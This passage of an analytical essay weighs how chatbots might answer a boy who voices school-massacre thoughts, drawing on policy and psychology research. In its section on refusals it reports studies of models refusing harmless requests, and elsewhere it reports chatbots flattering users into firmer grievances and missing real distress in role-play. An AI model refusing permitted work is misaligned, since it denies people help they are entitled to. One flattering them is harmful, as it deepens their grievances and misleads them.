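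The most serious worry is that people will stop talking. Taylor told Reuters that people in distress often share things online that they are too embarrassed to tell a person. If they learn that a chatbot's maker may call the police, the most frightened may keep their thoughts to themselves and the most determined may move to an unmonitored service. A 2025 study from New York University's Stern School of Business, cited by Reuters, found that stricter moderation had driven sympathizers of militant groups to less regulated services such as Telegram.

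Patients have continued to confide in therapists who have a duty to warn, which offers some reassurance that users would keep confiding in a chatbot that could report them. But users may be easier to scare off, because they can switch to another app in a minute, while a patient may want to keep his relationship with his therapist. A narrow threshold for reporting would probably help. Someone who confesses to dark thoughts should have no reason to fear the police, and companies could say so publicly. Nobody seems to have measured how many users hold back for fear of being reported.

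### Telling the user that a report is possible

In October 2026, a Florida sheriff announced the arrest of a woman who had allegedly told Claude that she planned to shoot up a sheriff's office. Anthropic's software had flagged her chats, and the company told the police after an employee judged the threat credible. She said she had used Claude like a "diary", apparently unaware that staff could read her chats (Wilkins, 2026, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*). Prosecutors charged her with making a written threat, a serious crime in Florida.

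A chatbot should tell users that other people may be brought in. Therapists normally explain the limits of confidentiality at the start, and people can't decide sensibly what to disclose if they think a monitored service is private. But a warning may silence a frightened person or alert someone who is planning an attack. The second risk is smaller than it looks, because the company already has the messages that caused concern and can act on them even if the user leaves.

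A company can state its general rule on reading and reporting chats in a short notice when someone opens an account. The chatbot can repeat the rule when the user asks whether the chat is private or starts naming real people. It might write, "This isn't completely private. If it looks as if someone could get hurt, people at the company may read it and contact the police." It should not use this as a threat to make him behave. Nor should it promise to keep a secret, or say that it has called for help, unless that is true.

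### How this view answers the five messages

When the boy says he keeps imagining everyone at his school dead, the chatbot should help him reach someone he can talk to. It can ask whether anyone at home knows and, if he mentions his mother, offer to help him write to her. He might send, "Can we talk tonight? School's been really bad and I'm having thoughts that scare me." If he would rather talk to a stranger, the chatbot can find a line that takes calls about more than suicide, tell him who will answer and suggest a first sentence. If the thoughts horrify him, it can mention that doctors and therapists often see people with such thoughts. A sentence of concern and a pasted hotline number would be a poor reply, because he has seen such numbers on posters and will probably scroll past this one.

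This view gives less guidance on the story in which a student kills everyone at school. The chatbot might ask the user whether a friend or teacher reads his writing, since someone who knows him could judge it better. But a teacher who read this story might take it to the school's threat-assessment team, and the chatbot shouldn't trick the user into showing it to her.

When a user says he admires a past attacker, the chatbot would ask who else he talks to about the attacker. If he mentions an online group that shares the attacker's beliefs, the chatbot could reasonably suggest an exit programme, which helps people leave extremist groups. If he says "nobody", he may be keeping his admiration to himself, and the chatbot would ask again whom he could tell.

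When the boy puts real classmates into the story, other people's safety is at stake. The chatbot declines to write it, explains that the chat isn't completely private and asks him to speak to the school counsellor that day, or to a parent if school has closed. It can help him write down what is wrong in words he could bear to read aloud. The company's systems should also send the conversation to a human reviewer at this point, because he may agree to talk to someone and then not do it.

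Once the boy says he has chosen a day, the chatbot asks him to hand the phone to an adult in the house, or to call the emergency number if he is alone and thinks he might act. It keeps the chat open while he does. Reviewers should see the message within minutes and contact the police if they believe him. But official channels can be slow. In the analyst's case, the arrest came about six days after the FBI's message to the local sheriff, and the boy may plan to act sooner than that.

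## The view that dark thoughts and violent fiction should be left alone

Some people think it is usually a mistake for a chatbot to treat violent thoughts as a problem to manage, as it does when it refuses the boy, counsels him or sends him to an adult. They think it should write dark fiction for anyone who wants it, respond to violent thoughts without alarm, and step in only when a user gives it reason to believe he means to act.

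### Imagining and doing

American courts have long protected private imagination from government control. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that the government could not punish a man for having obscene films at home. In 2011 it struck down a California law against selling violent video games to children. These rulings bind only governments, so a company may refuse to write any story. But civil-liberties advocates can fairly point out that many people now do their private writing with a chatbot, so a company's rules can restrict writing that is much like a diary.

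In 2001 a 15-year-old at a California high school showed two classmates a poem whose speaker warned that he could be the next pupil to kill students. A juvenile court found that he had made criminal threats and ordered 100 days in juvenile hall. Writers including the novelist J. M. Coetzee supported his appeal, and in 2004 the state's Supreme Court overturned the finding in *In re George T.* because the poem was too ambiguous to be a threat. The judges also thought the school had been right to investigate.

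Writers also have a practical complaint about moderation. In *Critiques on Moderation Policy for Fiction Writing*, a user of OpenAI's forum asked the company to allow realistic injuries and consequences that mature audiences generally accept, and to let writers state their intended audience and tone. *Crime and Punishment* would be a poor novel if Dostoevsky had not shown the murderer's thoughts.

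Another argument is that attackers are so rare that even a very good screening system would mostly flag harmless people. Suppose a million people tell a chatbot about violent thoughts in a year, and ten of them will go on to attack someone. A system that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags only 1% of the others would still flag about 10,000 harmless people. This is a strong reason not to send the police to everyone flagged, but it matters much less if the response is to ask each person a kind question.

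### Unwanted violent thoughts

Clinicians think an alarmed reply is most likely to harm people who are already horrified by what they imagine. Adam Radomsky and colleagues (2014) interviewed 777 university students in 13 countries about unwanted intrusive thoughts, and about 94% had had at least one in the previous three months. Most of these were doubts, such as whether a door was locked, but violent thoughts are also fairly common. When Christine Purdon and David Clark (1993) surveyed 293 Canadian students, about one in five men and one in twelve women had had the thought of pushing a stranger in front of a train or car. We can't tell from either survey how many people picture a massacre at their school.

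Most people who have an unwanted thought of hurting someone find it odd and forget it. A person with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) takes it as a sign of something terrible about himself. He may hide the kitchen knives, avoid children, or go over his memories to check that he hasn't hurt anyone. These acts are compulsions, which become habits because they bring relief for a while. Clinicians informally call this form "harm OCD".

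Psychologists call one of the beliefs that sustain obsessive-compulsive disorder "thought-action fusion". In its moral form, it is the belief that thinking of a killing is nearly as bad as committing one, and in its other form, that thinking of a killing makes it more likely to happen. A chatbot that treats a violent image as a warning sign responds as if both beliefs were true.

A large American survey by Ayelet Ruscio and colleagues (2010) found that 2.3% of adults had experienced OCD at some point in their lives, and about a quarter of those had had obsessions about harm. ChatGPT has at least a billion weekly users, who only roughly resemble American adults. At the same rates, over five million of them would have had OCD with obsessions about harm.

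David Veale and colleagues (2009), writing for psychiatrists, said there were no recorded cases of someone with OCD carrying out a violent obsession, and warned that clinicians who don't recognize the disorder can do harm with an unnecessary risk assessment. Yet when Kimberly Glazier and colleagues (2013) sent short case descriptions to 360 American psychologists, nearly a third of those who read about a patient with aggressive obsessions failed to identify OCD. A chatbot with one sentence to go on will presumably also mistake some obsessions for threats, and it will presumably miss some real threats, because someone can have OCD and also be angry enough to hurt somebody.

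### Why reassurance can be as bad as alarm

When someone is frightened by his violent thoughts, it is fine to tell him once that he would never act on them, and an accurate explanation that such thoughts are common can be a great relief. But when the doubt comes back and he asks again, asking has become another compulsion, and each answer strengthens his sense that he needs reassurance. A chatbot can make this worse because it will answer the same question forty times in a night.

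In exposure and response prevention, the standard treatment for OCD, the patient deliberately faces the thought without performing the compulsion until the thought becomes less distressing. Some patients write a detailed account of their worst fear coming true, in which they kill someone they love, and reread it daily. A safety filter couldn't distinguish this homework from a violent fantasy. But a therapist knows the patient and chooses the scene, so it doesn't follow that a chatbot should write such scripts for anyone who says they have OCD.

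A better reply to the fortieth question would be something like, "We've been over this a few times tonight, and I notice the relief doesn't last. I don't think another answer from me will help. Have you talked to anyone about OCD?"

### What the white bear experiments found

Defenders of this view often add that telling people not to think about violence makes them think about it more. The idea comes from an experiment by Daniel Wegner and colleagues (1987). Students talked aloud for five minutes while trying not to think of a white bear, and rang a bell whenever it came to mind. They couldn't keep it out, and when the experimenters then told them to think of the bear, they did so more often than students who had been free to think of it from the start.

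Later studies have narrowed the claim that suppressing a thought makes it come back more. Deming Wang and colleagues (2020) combined 31 studies and found that thoughts did rebound after people stopped suppressing them, but came back more during suppression itself only when people were also busy with another mental task. Zulkayda Mamat and Michael Anderson (2023) trained 120 people over three days to block fearful thoughts about the future. The suppressed fears became less vivid, participants' mental health improved on average, and the researchers found no sign of a rebound.

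Those fears were ordinary worries, not obsessions, so the result doesn't overturn the treatment of OCD. But it does mean that the case against an alarmed chatbot shouldn't rest on the white bear experiments, in which suppressing a thought made it return. The better-supported worry is that an alarmed reply will convince a frightened person that his thought is dangerous, whether or not it makes him think it more often.

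### What OpenAI and Anthropic allow

Neither company forbids violence in fiction. OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old and judged them similar in philosophy and practice, with the red lines unchanged, so an older version is probably still a fair guide to how OpenAI wants its models to handle violent stories.

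In its October 2025 text, OpenAI (2025) ruled out extreme gore except in artistic, historical, scientific and similar contexts. So a model may write a murder scene, even a bloody one if the work calls for it. It may not give detailed, usable steps for hurting people in any context, including a story. It also may not praise extremist agendas that promote violence.

What the user has said about himself can also change the answer. A model may calculate the volume of a spherical bomb for someone who is curious, but not for someone who says he is building one, even though the formula is in school textbooks. OpenAI reasons that helping him would implicitly endorse his plan. When the user's intention is unclear, the model should usually assume the best and comply, and it should never question him to decide whether to refuse. If a user writes "I want to shoot someone", OpenAI prefers a sympathetic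 reply that suggests talking to somebody, and it treats a bare refusal as a minor fault.

OpenAI makes an exception for sensitive text that the user has supplied, which a model may edit, translate or summarize provided it adds nothing dangerous. ChatGPT could perhaps correct the spelling in a massacre scene that the boy wrote himself. OpenAI argues that this can do little extra harm because the user already has the text. That argument works for information but is less convincing for a fantasy, since polishing the scene is one way of dwelling on it.

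Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection in the 2026 revision on how earlier conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people intend. This gives ChatGPT more reason to consider the previous message when interpreting a request for a story. But in a passage of the revision that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI also warns that a model risks paternalism if it privately decides what someone "really" wants, and horror writers would want ChatGPT to heed that warning.

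Anthropic puts more weight on judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes the values and behaviour the company intends for Claude. It lists refusing to engage with fiction and assuming bad intent on thin evidence among the familiar failings of an over-cautious model. When a user asks for a realistic portrayal of a crime, Claude is meant to weigh the value of the creative work against the chance that someone will misuse the information. Claude can imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and look for the reply that would be best across all of them. It can also drop a role if the role-play seems to be harming the user.

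OpenAI and Anthropic would probably both let their models write a story about a killing at an invented school for a user with no history. If the user has already said "I keep imagining everyone at my school dead", both companies give their models grounds to hesitate. A novelist who runs into an OpenAI rule can look it up and argue with it, whereas Claude weighs each case, which makes its response harder to predict but lets it take account of cases nobody wrote a rule for. Mowshowitz thinks this contrast between rules and character has, if anything, widened.

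In October 2025 OpenAI described a protected version of ChatGPT for under-18s that reduces graphic content and violent role-play. It said it would use this version whenever it was unsure of someone's age, so some adult novelists will get it too.

### How often models refuse harmless requests

Writers had good reason to complain about early chatbots, whose caution was mostly indiscriminate. Paul Röttger and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, including questions about killing characters in video games and "killing", or stopping, a computer program. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright. Justin Cui and colleagues (2024) later tested models on 80,000 prompts and found that those which refused the most harmful requests also tended to refuse the most harmless ones, with a correlation close to 0.9.

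Newer models do much better on average. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 refused well under 1% of harmless requests in its own tests. But those requests covered many subjects, so the refusal rate for violent fiction could still be high. A benchmark built on puns about killing computer programs is also a poor test of whether a model will write a convincing murder, because a model may agree to write the scene and then replace the violence with characters discussing their feelings. *NSFW Model Testing Details*, from the writing software company Novelcrafter, is more useful. It tests 2026 models on fiction at three levels of graphic violence. The lowest includes bar fights with little blood, and the next allows deaths and more detailed injuries.

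Over-refusal is only half of the problem, since most chatbots in CCDH's tests were far too willing to help. Models can also miss real distress during role-play. Telos' *The Oldest Failure Mode in Chatbot Safety Still Isn't Fixed* tested this in May 2026 by running a harmful role-play ten times on each of twelve leading models. Partway through, the user inside the fiction began to show signs of real distress, and only one of the five providers had a flagship range that handled this consistently. Leaving fiction alone is much safer when the model can detect that the user is no longer role-playing.

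### A story set in the boy's own school

The argument from free imagination sounds like a single thought, but it has several premises:

1. Imagining a killing, or writing one down, injures nobody.
2. It doesn't make the writer more likely to kill.
3. The people and places in the story are invented.
4. The text contains nothing that would help someone carry out an attack.
5. A model should write what a person asks for unless doing so would harm someone.

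If all five hold, the model should write the story. They hold well enough for most crime fiction. The second is a question of fact, so appeals to liberty can't settle it, though few people would worry about it with an ordinary reader of thrillers.

Suppose the boy now asks for a scene in which named classmates die in his own school. The third premise is false in this case. The fourth becomes doubtful too, because a scene that follows a killer through a real building, at a real time of day, is partly a description of how to do it. Even if the chatbot doesn't know the building, the boy can describe the corridors and the chatbot would arrange them into a route. The first premise also weakens, because other people can see the text. A girl who finds a vivid account of her own murder on a classmate's phone is harmed, even if he never meant to act on it.

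A defender can rightly object that novelists often borrow real people, and that a teenager writes about his school because it's the only place he knows. But the story rarely needs the real people or the real school. If the chatbot offers to invent a school and a class, a boy who wants a story about rage and its consequences loses almost nothing. If he insists on the real names, he wants them for some reason other than the story, though he may only want to shock his friends. The chatbot can decline without knowing his reason, because his classmates have a claim not to appear in the scene whatever he intends.

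### Leaving out targets, method and glory

Some defenders therefore propose a compromise in which the model writes freely about violence but leaves out real targets, usable methods and glorification. Fiction loses very little without real targets, as the invented school shows. It loses only slightly more without usable methods, because a thriller writer can convince readers that the killer is competent without giving a working procedure. OpenAI has moved in the same direction with safe completions, an approach it introduced with GPT-5 in 2025. It trains the model to judge whether its answer is safe and to rely less on guessing the user's intent.

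Glorification of violence is harder to judge. A killer who thinks himself magnificent is a legitimate narrator, and a model that made every murderer miserable by the last page would be writing propaganda. The model has to distinguish a character who admires himself from a story that presents him as admirable. Critics have argued about that distinction in many published novels, and a model will sometimes get it wrong.

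Some writers accept the risk is real. Stephen King let an early novel about a school shooting go out of print after several young attackers were found to have owned or read it. He didn't believe the book had made them killers, but he thought it might have acted as an accelerant. King decided long after publication, with some evidence to go on. A chatbot has to decide before it writes each story, but unlike King, it may have some information about the one person who will read it.

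### How this view answers the five messages

When a boy tells a chatbot that he keeps imagining everyone at his school dead, the chatbot stays calm and curious. It could write, "That's a grim picture to keep having. Does it upset you, or is it more like a daydream?" If it upsets him, the chatbot explains that unwanted violent images are common and that having one doesn't mean he wants it to happen. It mentions OCD if he describes checking or avoiding things. It doesn't paste in a crisis number. If he'd rather talk about his history homework, it lets him.

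People who hold this view disagree about whether the chatbot should write the story about a student who kills everyone at school. A strict civil libertarian would say yes, since the boy has threatened no one. A novelist might agree and suggest starting the morning after, with the killer's sister. Many clinicians would first want to know how the boy felt about the images. The case for writing the story is weaker for the boy than for a stranger, and how much weaker depends on whether rehearsing violence in words makes actual violence more likely.

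When asked "What was he like?", the chatbot answers as a good history teacher would. It tells the truth about the man and the people he killed, and leaves out his slogans and methods. ChatGPT would hold back more than that under OpenAI's October measures. Defenders of this view would call that a loss, since a boy who gets no sober answer can easily find an admiring one elsewhere.

Most of them stop at the fourth message. The chatbot says it won't write about real people being killed, offers to make up a school instead, and asks what has been going on with those classmates. Offering a made-up school no longer makes sense if he has begun to sound serious.

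Then he says he has chosen a day. The freedom to imagine doesn't cover a plan, so the chatbot asks him, "Do you mean in the story, or in real life?" Unless he makes clear he means the story, even a committed defender of dark fiction would want the chatbot to get him to an adult and would want the company's reviewers to read the chat.

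## Whether rehearsing violence in words makes it more likely

People who would write the story for the boy assume it won't make him more likely to kill anyone, while people who would refuse suspect it might. Violent fantasies are so common that most of them clearly don't lead to violence. Some psychologists have argued that going over a fantasy repeatedly raises the small risk that remains, others that it lowers the risk, and others that it does neither.

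### What rehearsal might do

In the 1980s the psychologist Rowell Huesmann proposed that people remember familiar sequences of behaviour as "scripts". Someone who often eats in restaurants has a script for ordering, eating and paying, and follows it without much thought. *Cognitive Control Processes and Defense Mechanisms That Influence Aggressive Reactions* explains that people acquire aggressive scripts by watching others and by finding that aggression gets them what they want.

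Rehearsing a script makes it come to mind more easily, particularly if the rehearsal is recent, frequent, vivid and exciting. But before acting on a script, a person weighs it against their beliefs and goals, and nearly everyone rejects a script for murder. *When severe violence becomes a script*, which applies Huesmann's theory to a rare kind of killing, uses this step to explain why millions of people can follow coverage of a crime and almost none copy it. If the theory is right, a chatbot could do harm by making a violent script easier to recall or by weakening the person's reasons for rejecting it.

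Research on planning suggests a more specific danger, that rehearsing a plan tied to a cue could make someone more likely to carry it out. Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran study "if-then" plans, which tie an action to a cue, as in "if it's seven o'clock, I'll go for a run". When the cue appears, the person acts with less deliberation. In 2006 they combined 94 tests and found that such plans had a medium-to-large effect on whether people achieved their goals (d = 0.65). With Olivia Listrom, they later reviewed 642 tests and found that the plans worked better when people strongly wanted the goal and had rehearsed the plan.

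The goals studied were mostly ordinary ones, such as eating better or studying. Still, a story in which a student attacks at a set moment in the school day has the form of an if-then plan, and so does a fantasy that includes a date. The effect of such a plan depends on the person wanting the goal, so the same story could be harmless to a horror fan but dangerous to someone who has partly decided to carry out an attack.

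People who believe in catharsis expect rehearsing violence in words to make it less likely. Breuer and Freud thought that an injured person could discharge the feeling through a reaction such as revenge, and many people now think that anger builds up until it is released. If they are right, the boy will be less dangerous after he gets his story.

It's also possible that violent fantasy doesn't itself cause violence. Anger may lead a person both to imagine hitting someone and, occasionally, to do it. In that case the fantasy would be a useful warning sign, but stopping it would not prevent any violence.

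### Experiments on venting

Catharsis is the easiest of these ideas to test, because researchers can make people angry and let some of them vent. Bushman tested it on 600 students in *Does Venting Anger Feed or Extinguish the Flame?* (2002). Each student wrote a short essay on abortion and got it back with terrible marks from a fictitious fellow student and the comment "This is one of the worst essays I have read!"

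A third of the students then hit a punching bag while looking at a photograph of their supposed critic and thinking about that person. Another third hit the bag while thinking about getting fit, and the rest sat quietly for two minutes. Everyone rated their anger and played a game in which they could blast the critic with loud noise.

Students who had thought about the critic were angrier than those who had sat still (d = 0.31) and gave harsher blasts of noise (d = 0.30). Here, d is the difference between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. For anger, this means that a randomly chosen student who had thought about the critic would be angrier than one who had sat still about 59% of the time. One man who had thought about the critic became so angry that he punched a hole in the laboratory wall.

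Students who had thought about fitness did not differ significantly from the quiet group in anger or aggression, although they had hit the bag more often than those who thought about the critic. This suggests that dwelling on the critic did more harm than the punching. Bushman had no group that thought about the critic without hitting anything, so the experiment can't show what brooding does alone. But he also describes an earlier study of writing, which is closer than boxing to what the boy is doing. Students read about a professor's unfairness and then wrote for 20 minutes. Those who wrote about their feelings ended up angrier than those who wrote about dull subjects such as the layout of a post office.

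*A meta-analytic review of anger management activities that increase or decrease arousal* (Kjærvik and Bushman, 2024) pooled 154 studies with 10,189 participants. Activities that raise arousal, such as running or hitting a bag, had no effect on average (g = −0.02, where g is read like d and a negative figure means less anger or aggression). Aggressive activities did no worse than the others. Venting therefore seems more often useless than harmful, and Bushman's earlier, stronger result probably depended on asking people to picture the person they hated.

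Calming activities, such as relaxation and meditation, did much better, with an average effect of −0.63. But most of these studies used people who had not just been provoked. Among provoked participants, the effect shrank to −0.22 and was no longer statistically significant, so a breathing exercise may do much less for someone who is already furious.

Participants were randomly assigned to vent or not, so these experiments can show what venting causes. They are weak evidence about violence, though, because the worst outcome was a loud noise through headphones, and a student who would happily turn up the volume on a rude critic may be very unlikely to hit him.

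The idea of catharsis may also be more dangerous because it is partly true. According to *When severe violence becomes a script*, Michael Daffern and Flora Gilbert, who have reviewed the research on aggressive scripts and violent fantasy, argue that rehearsal reinforces itself because it temporarily relieves bad feelings. The boy could honestly say that the story made him feel better. He might then come back for another whenever he felt humiliated, and someone who believes in catharsis would count each visit as a success.

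### Violent thoughts and later violence

Researchers can't randomly assign people to have violent fantasies for years, so they study people who already have them. In the survey by Fernandez and colleagues, people who more often thought about hurting others also reported more aggression since the age of 13. The researchers write that rehearsal "predicted" aggression, but they mean this statistically. The aggression had already happened, so some participants may have been remembering old fights.

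Gilbert and Daffern found that offenders who rehearsed aggression more were also more aggressive and more likely to believe that violence is acceptable, but each of these could contribute to the others. In a study of 131 prisoners that Fernandez and colleagues summarize, anger was the most common emotion during rehearsal, but prisoners with longer histories of aggression were more likely to feel excited, so for some people fantasy is more than a by-product of anger.

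*A Cross-Sectional Study Investigating the Relationship Between Alexithymia and Suicide* tested whether male prisoners with frequent violent thoughts were angrier or had more trouble identifying their own feelings (alexithymia). Among the 77 men studied, only anger was significantly related to the thoughts.

Following people over time at least establishes that the thoughts came before the violence. In a study published in 2000, Thomas Grisso and colleagues asked 1,136 psychiatric patients in American hospitals about violent thoughts, then followed them for 20 weeks after discharge. About a third reported such thoughts in hospital. The thoughts were more strongly linked to later violence in some groups, including patients with severe symptoms and those who still had violent thoughts after they went home. Persistence seems to be a worse sign than a single report. But this doesn't show that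 persistent thoughts caused the violence, because something else, such as a bitter family feud at home, could have sustained the thoughts and led to the violence.

*Shaping aggressive personality in adolescence* (Murray, Obsuth and colleagues, 2016) reports a stricter test, using measures of violent thoughts, aggressive behaviour and self-control from the same young people in the Zurich cohort at 15 and 17. Violent thoughts at 15 did not significantly predict aggression at 17 beyond what earlier aggression predicted, but aggression at 15 did predict violent thoughts at 17. The researchers think violent thoughts are more likely to be a reaction to aggression, or to share its causes, than to produce it.

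This is the best evidence for the view that fantasy merely accompanies aggression, but a study with two years between measurements would not detect a fantasy that made a boy more dangerous for an afternoon. The thoughts were also very stable between 15 and 17, so they couldn't explain much change in aggression.

In *The role of self-regulatory control processes in understanding aggressive ideations and behaviors*, Plessen, Constanty and colleagues (2023) studied the shorter interval by texting 62 boys aged 12 to 18 four times a day for nine weekdays. Each time, the boys reported whether they had thought about hurting someone since the last message, and whether they had insulted or shouted at anyone. More intense violent thoughts at one message predicted verbal aggression at the next, with an odds ratio of 1.38 per standard deviation. For a boy with a one-in-five chance of verbal aggression,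 an increase of one standard deviation would raise that chance to about one in four. Anger on one day also predicted violent thoughts the next.

The violent thoughts came a few hours before the outbursts, as script theory would suggest. But the final model didn't adjust for whether a boy was already shouting at the earlier prompt. A quarrel that lasted from lunch until evening would produce violent thoughts at midday and insults at four o'clock without either causing the other. Plessen and colleagues also did not measure physical violence, and they left the effect of behaviour on later thoughts to future work.

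These findings justify taking violent thoughts seriously as a warning sign, as clinicians already do. The HCR-20, a widely used guide to assessing violence risk, has an item on them. But the findings don't show that the thoughts cause violence. *Antisocial Disorders in Adolescence and Youth*, a systematic review published in 2020, also found it unclear whether violent ideation causes aggression or reflects it.

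### What a partner adds

Almost all of this research concerns people rehearsing alone, whereas a chatbot replies, and threat assessors think this difference matters a great deal. Andrea Ringrose, who described "facilitated fixation" to Mother Jones, added that a chatbot lets people make a plan in a few minutes that they could never have made by themselves.

Another assessor, the one who said technical answers give insecure people a feeling of power, called that feeling "intoxicating and reinforcing". He also thought they enjoyed getting away with something. If he is right, an answer could be harmful even if the user could have found the same facts in a library, because part of the thrill is getting it from a chatbot that isn't supposed to give it.

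This is expert observation by assessors who have seen confidential evidence that researchers haven't, and who notice details that a questionnaire would miss. But the assessors don't meet users who wrote violent stories with a chatbot and lost interest. One leading practitioner also warned Mother Jones that individual cases don't prove the technology can cause violence by itself, since attackers usually have several motives and influences.

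Older research on friendship gives their account some support. In 1996 Thomas Dishion and colleagues published a study of 186 boys aged 13 and 14, whom they had filmed talking with a friend. Some pairs laughed and warmed up when the talk turned to breaking rules. Boys in those pairs became more delinquent over the next two years, even after the researchers accounted for earlier delinquency. Dishion called this "deviancy training". A chatbot that responded with more enthusiasm whenever a user mentioned killing could train him in much the same way, although it has no standing among his classmates and he may care less about its reactions.

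Amanda Rose and colleagues studied "co-rumination", in which friends go over their problems together at length. They followed 813 children and teenagers for six months and found that co-rumination predicted closer friendships in both sexes, but also more depression and anxiety in girls. The study wasn't about violence, but it suggests that a conversation can feel supportive and still leave someone worse off.

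The closest experiment with chatbots is about ordinary quarrels. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) ran two studies with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a flattering chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also trusted it more and rated its answers more highly. Because the researchers assigned the chatbots at random, this is good evidence that a chatbot's agreement can strengthen a grievance within a single conversation. But refusing to make peace after a quarrel is still far from attacking someone.

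Moore and colleagues offer evidence from real chat logs, though it can't separate cause from effect. In 37.5% of messages, the chatbots told users that the users or their ideas had great significance. Conversations tended to run longer after such messages. This fits the assessors' remarks about a sense of power, but users who felt important may have prompted the praise and kept chatting for other reasons.

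No published experiment appears to have tested whether writing violent fantasies with a chatbot makes people angrier or more aggressive.

### The comparison with violent games

Researchers have studied this question in video games for decades and still disagree. In 2018 Anna Prescott and colleagues combined 24 studies that had followed more than 17,000 young people over time. Playing violent games predicted slightly more physical aggression later, with a standardized effect of about 0.08 after adjustment for earlier aggression and other factors. Two years later Aaron Drummond and colleagues analysed 28 such studies, found a correlation of about 0.06, and argued that it was too small to matter. The two teams reached similar estimates but disagree about whether they reflect a real influence and whether anyone should worry about it.

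In the Zurich data, Eisner and colleagues found that watching adult-rated material at 11 was associated with more violent ideation at 17 to 24 among boys. When they took account of how aggressive the boys already were as children, the association fell by almost two-thirds and was no longer statistically significant, which may mean that aggressive children simply like violent films.

This is a reason to expect a small average effect from violent stories too. But a game gives every player the same invented enemies, while a chatbot can set a story in the corridor where the user was humiliated last week and rewrite it until it matches what he imagines. The research on games therefore applies more to the boy's second message, in which he asks for a story about an unnamed student, than to his fourth, in which he names his classmates.

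### Which features of a reply might matter

Nobody seems to have tested how particular features of a chatbot's reply affect someone with violent fantasies. The suggestions below are inferences from the mechanisms, and some are stronger than others.

If script theory is right, vivid detail is a risk because it makes a scene easier to recall. A chatbot could leave out such detail without hurting the story much, since a writer can convey a death in one sentence and readers interested in the characters will hardly miss the rest.

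Narrating the attack as "you" puts the reader in the attacker's place. Some evidence suggests that this inside view is worse. In 2012 Dominik Mischkowski and colleagues provoked students, then asked some to relive the incident through their own eyes and others to watch it from a distance. Those who watched from a distance were less angry and less aggressive. However, when Lisa Libby and colleagues asked Americans to picture themselves voting in the 2004 presidential election, 90% of those who saw themselves from the outside went on to vote, compared with 72% of those who imagined it through their own eyes. Changing "you" to "he" may therefore achieve little if the boy is obviously the student in the story.

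If rehearsal works like an if-then plan, the main concern is ordered steps. A story that moves minute by minute through the day of an attack gives the reader a sequence to follow, even if it contains no technical information, unlike a story that jumps from a quarrel to a funeral. The harm would be greatest with a user who already wants to act, and a chat seldom shows whether someone does.

Praising a violent fantasy could do more harm than adding detail to it. Most people reject a violent script when they weigh it against what they believe, and a chatbot that calls the fantasy powerful or the anger righteous directly undermines that judgement. Dishion's studies of filmed friendships and Cheng's work on flattering chatbots both suggest that approval changes people. Approval can be subtle, since a lonely boy could take a comment on the prose, such as "what a gripping scene", as admiration for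 him.

If the script account is right, interrupting a rehearsal should help, because an unfinished rehearsal is weaker. In Bushman's experiment, students who thought about fitness were slightly less angry than those who thought about their critic (d = 0.22). A chatbot could interrupt by asking what the boy had for dinner or whether his brother is home. But if it did this every time he mentioned his feelings, he would reasonably conclude that it wasn't listening.

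Imagining the aftermath might also help, because a script includes what happens next. Eisner and colleagues cite a theory that violent fantasies evolved partly to let people calculate consequences, and someone who pictures his mother hearing the news may recoil from the idea. But a boy who admires a past attacker may be imagining fame, and the aftermath could be what attracts him most. A chatbot that described the headlines would add to that attraction, so it would do better to ask about someone he loves.

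Lowering the user's arousal has the best general support, but its effect on someone who has just been provoked is the least certain. In Kjærvik and Bushman's review, calming exercises delivered by digital devices reduced anger and aggression, with an average effect of −0.40, so a person doesn't have to deliver them. Exercises that also involved thinking, such as mindfulness-based therapy, worked better than purely physical relaxation.

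If-then plans can protect people as well. Clinicians help suicidal patients write down what they will do and whom they will call when the urge returns. In a study of 1,640 patients at American veterans' hospitals, Barbara Stanley and colleagues (2018) found about 45% fewer suicidal acts over six months among those who made such a plan and received follow-up calls. The study compared hospitals that offered both with hospitals that didn't, so other differences between the hospitals may have contributed. A chatbot could help the boy write a plan such as "If the picture comes back tonight, I'll go and sit in the kitchen with Mum."

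Writing a massacre scene clearly helps only if catharsis works, and catharsis has the weakest evidence of the theories. If fantasy merely accompanies anger, the scene makes little difference, and the chatbot should pay attention to whatever is making the user angry. That would be sensible under the other theories too, so the chatbot can ask about the cause, such as something that happened at school, without knowing which theory is right.

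### A study that could settle it

A useful experiment would begin like Bushman's, with researchers mildly provoking consenting adults. A chatbot would then write a revenge story with some participants, talk calmly about the insult with others, refuse to discuss it with a third group, and discuss something dull with the rest. Within the story group, the researchers could vary detail, narration and praise separately. They would measure anger and aggression that day, then send short surveys for several weeks to see whether the fantasy came back.

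*Emotional and Cognitive Responses to Theatrical Representations of Aggressive Behavior* compared people who acted out an aggressive event, told it, watched it or heard someone tell it. A chatbot study could similarly compare people who write a violent story with people who read one, to test whether writing the scene has more effect than reading it.

An experiment that encouraged some people to rehearse violence with a chatbot could measure the effect on anger but not on murder. If one in 100,000 people with violent fantasies would attack someone within a few years, and rehearsing doubled that risk, researchers would need about 2.4 million people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would expect about 47 attacks in the group they had encouraged to rehearse, roughly twice as many as in the other. No ethics committee could or should approve such an experiment.

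Companies often introduce a change to some users before others, and they could do the same to test how replies affect violent fantasies, without giving anyone a reply they thought harmful. If experts considered two replies equally acceptable, such as a brief refusal with an offer to talk and a longer conversation about the user's day, a company could assign them at random and compare how often users returned to the fantasy or made it more specific. Independent researchers would need access to the results, and teenagers would need stronger protection than a line in the terms of service. If a user stopped writing, it would be hard to tell whether he felt better or had moved to another chatbot.

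The people most likely to commit violence would be the hardest to keep in a study. Researchers can safely provoke volunteers with no history of violence, but those volunteers may respond differently from someone who has admired attackers for a year. If a participant wrote that he had chosen a day for an attack, the researchers would have to take him out of the experiment and get help, so they would not learn what the chatbot's reply alone would have done.

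## Whether details of past attacks lead to new ones

In his third message, the boy says he admires a past attacker and asks what that person was like. Some researchers think news of one attack makes another more likely, so a chatbot's answer might do harm even though the boy could find the same details in a newspaper archive. Nearly all the evidence about such contagion concerns press and television coverage.

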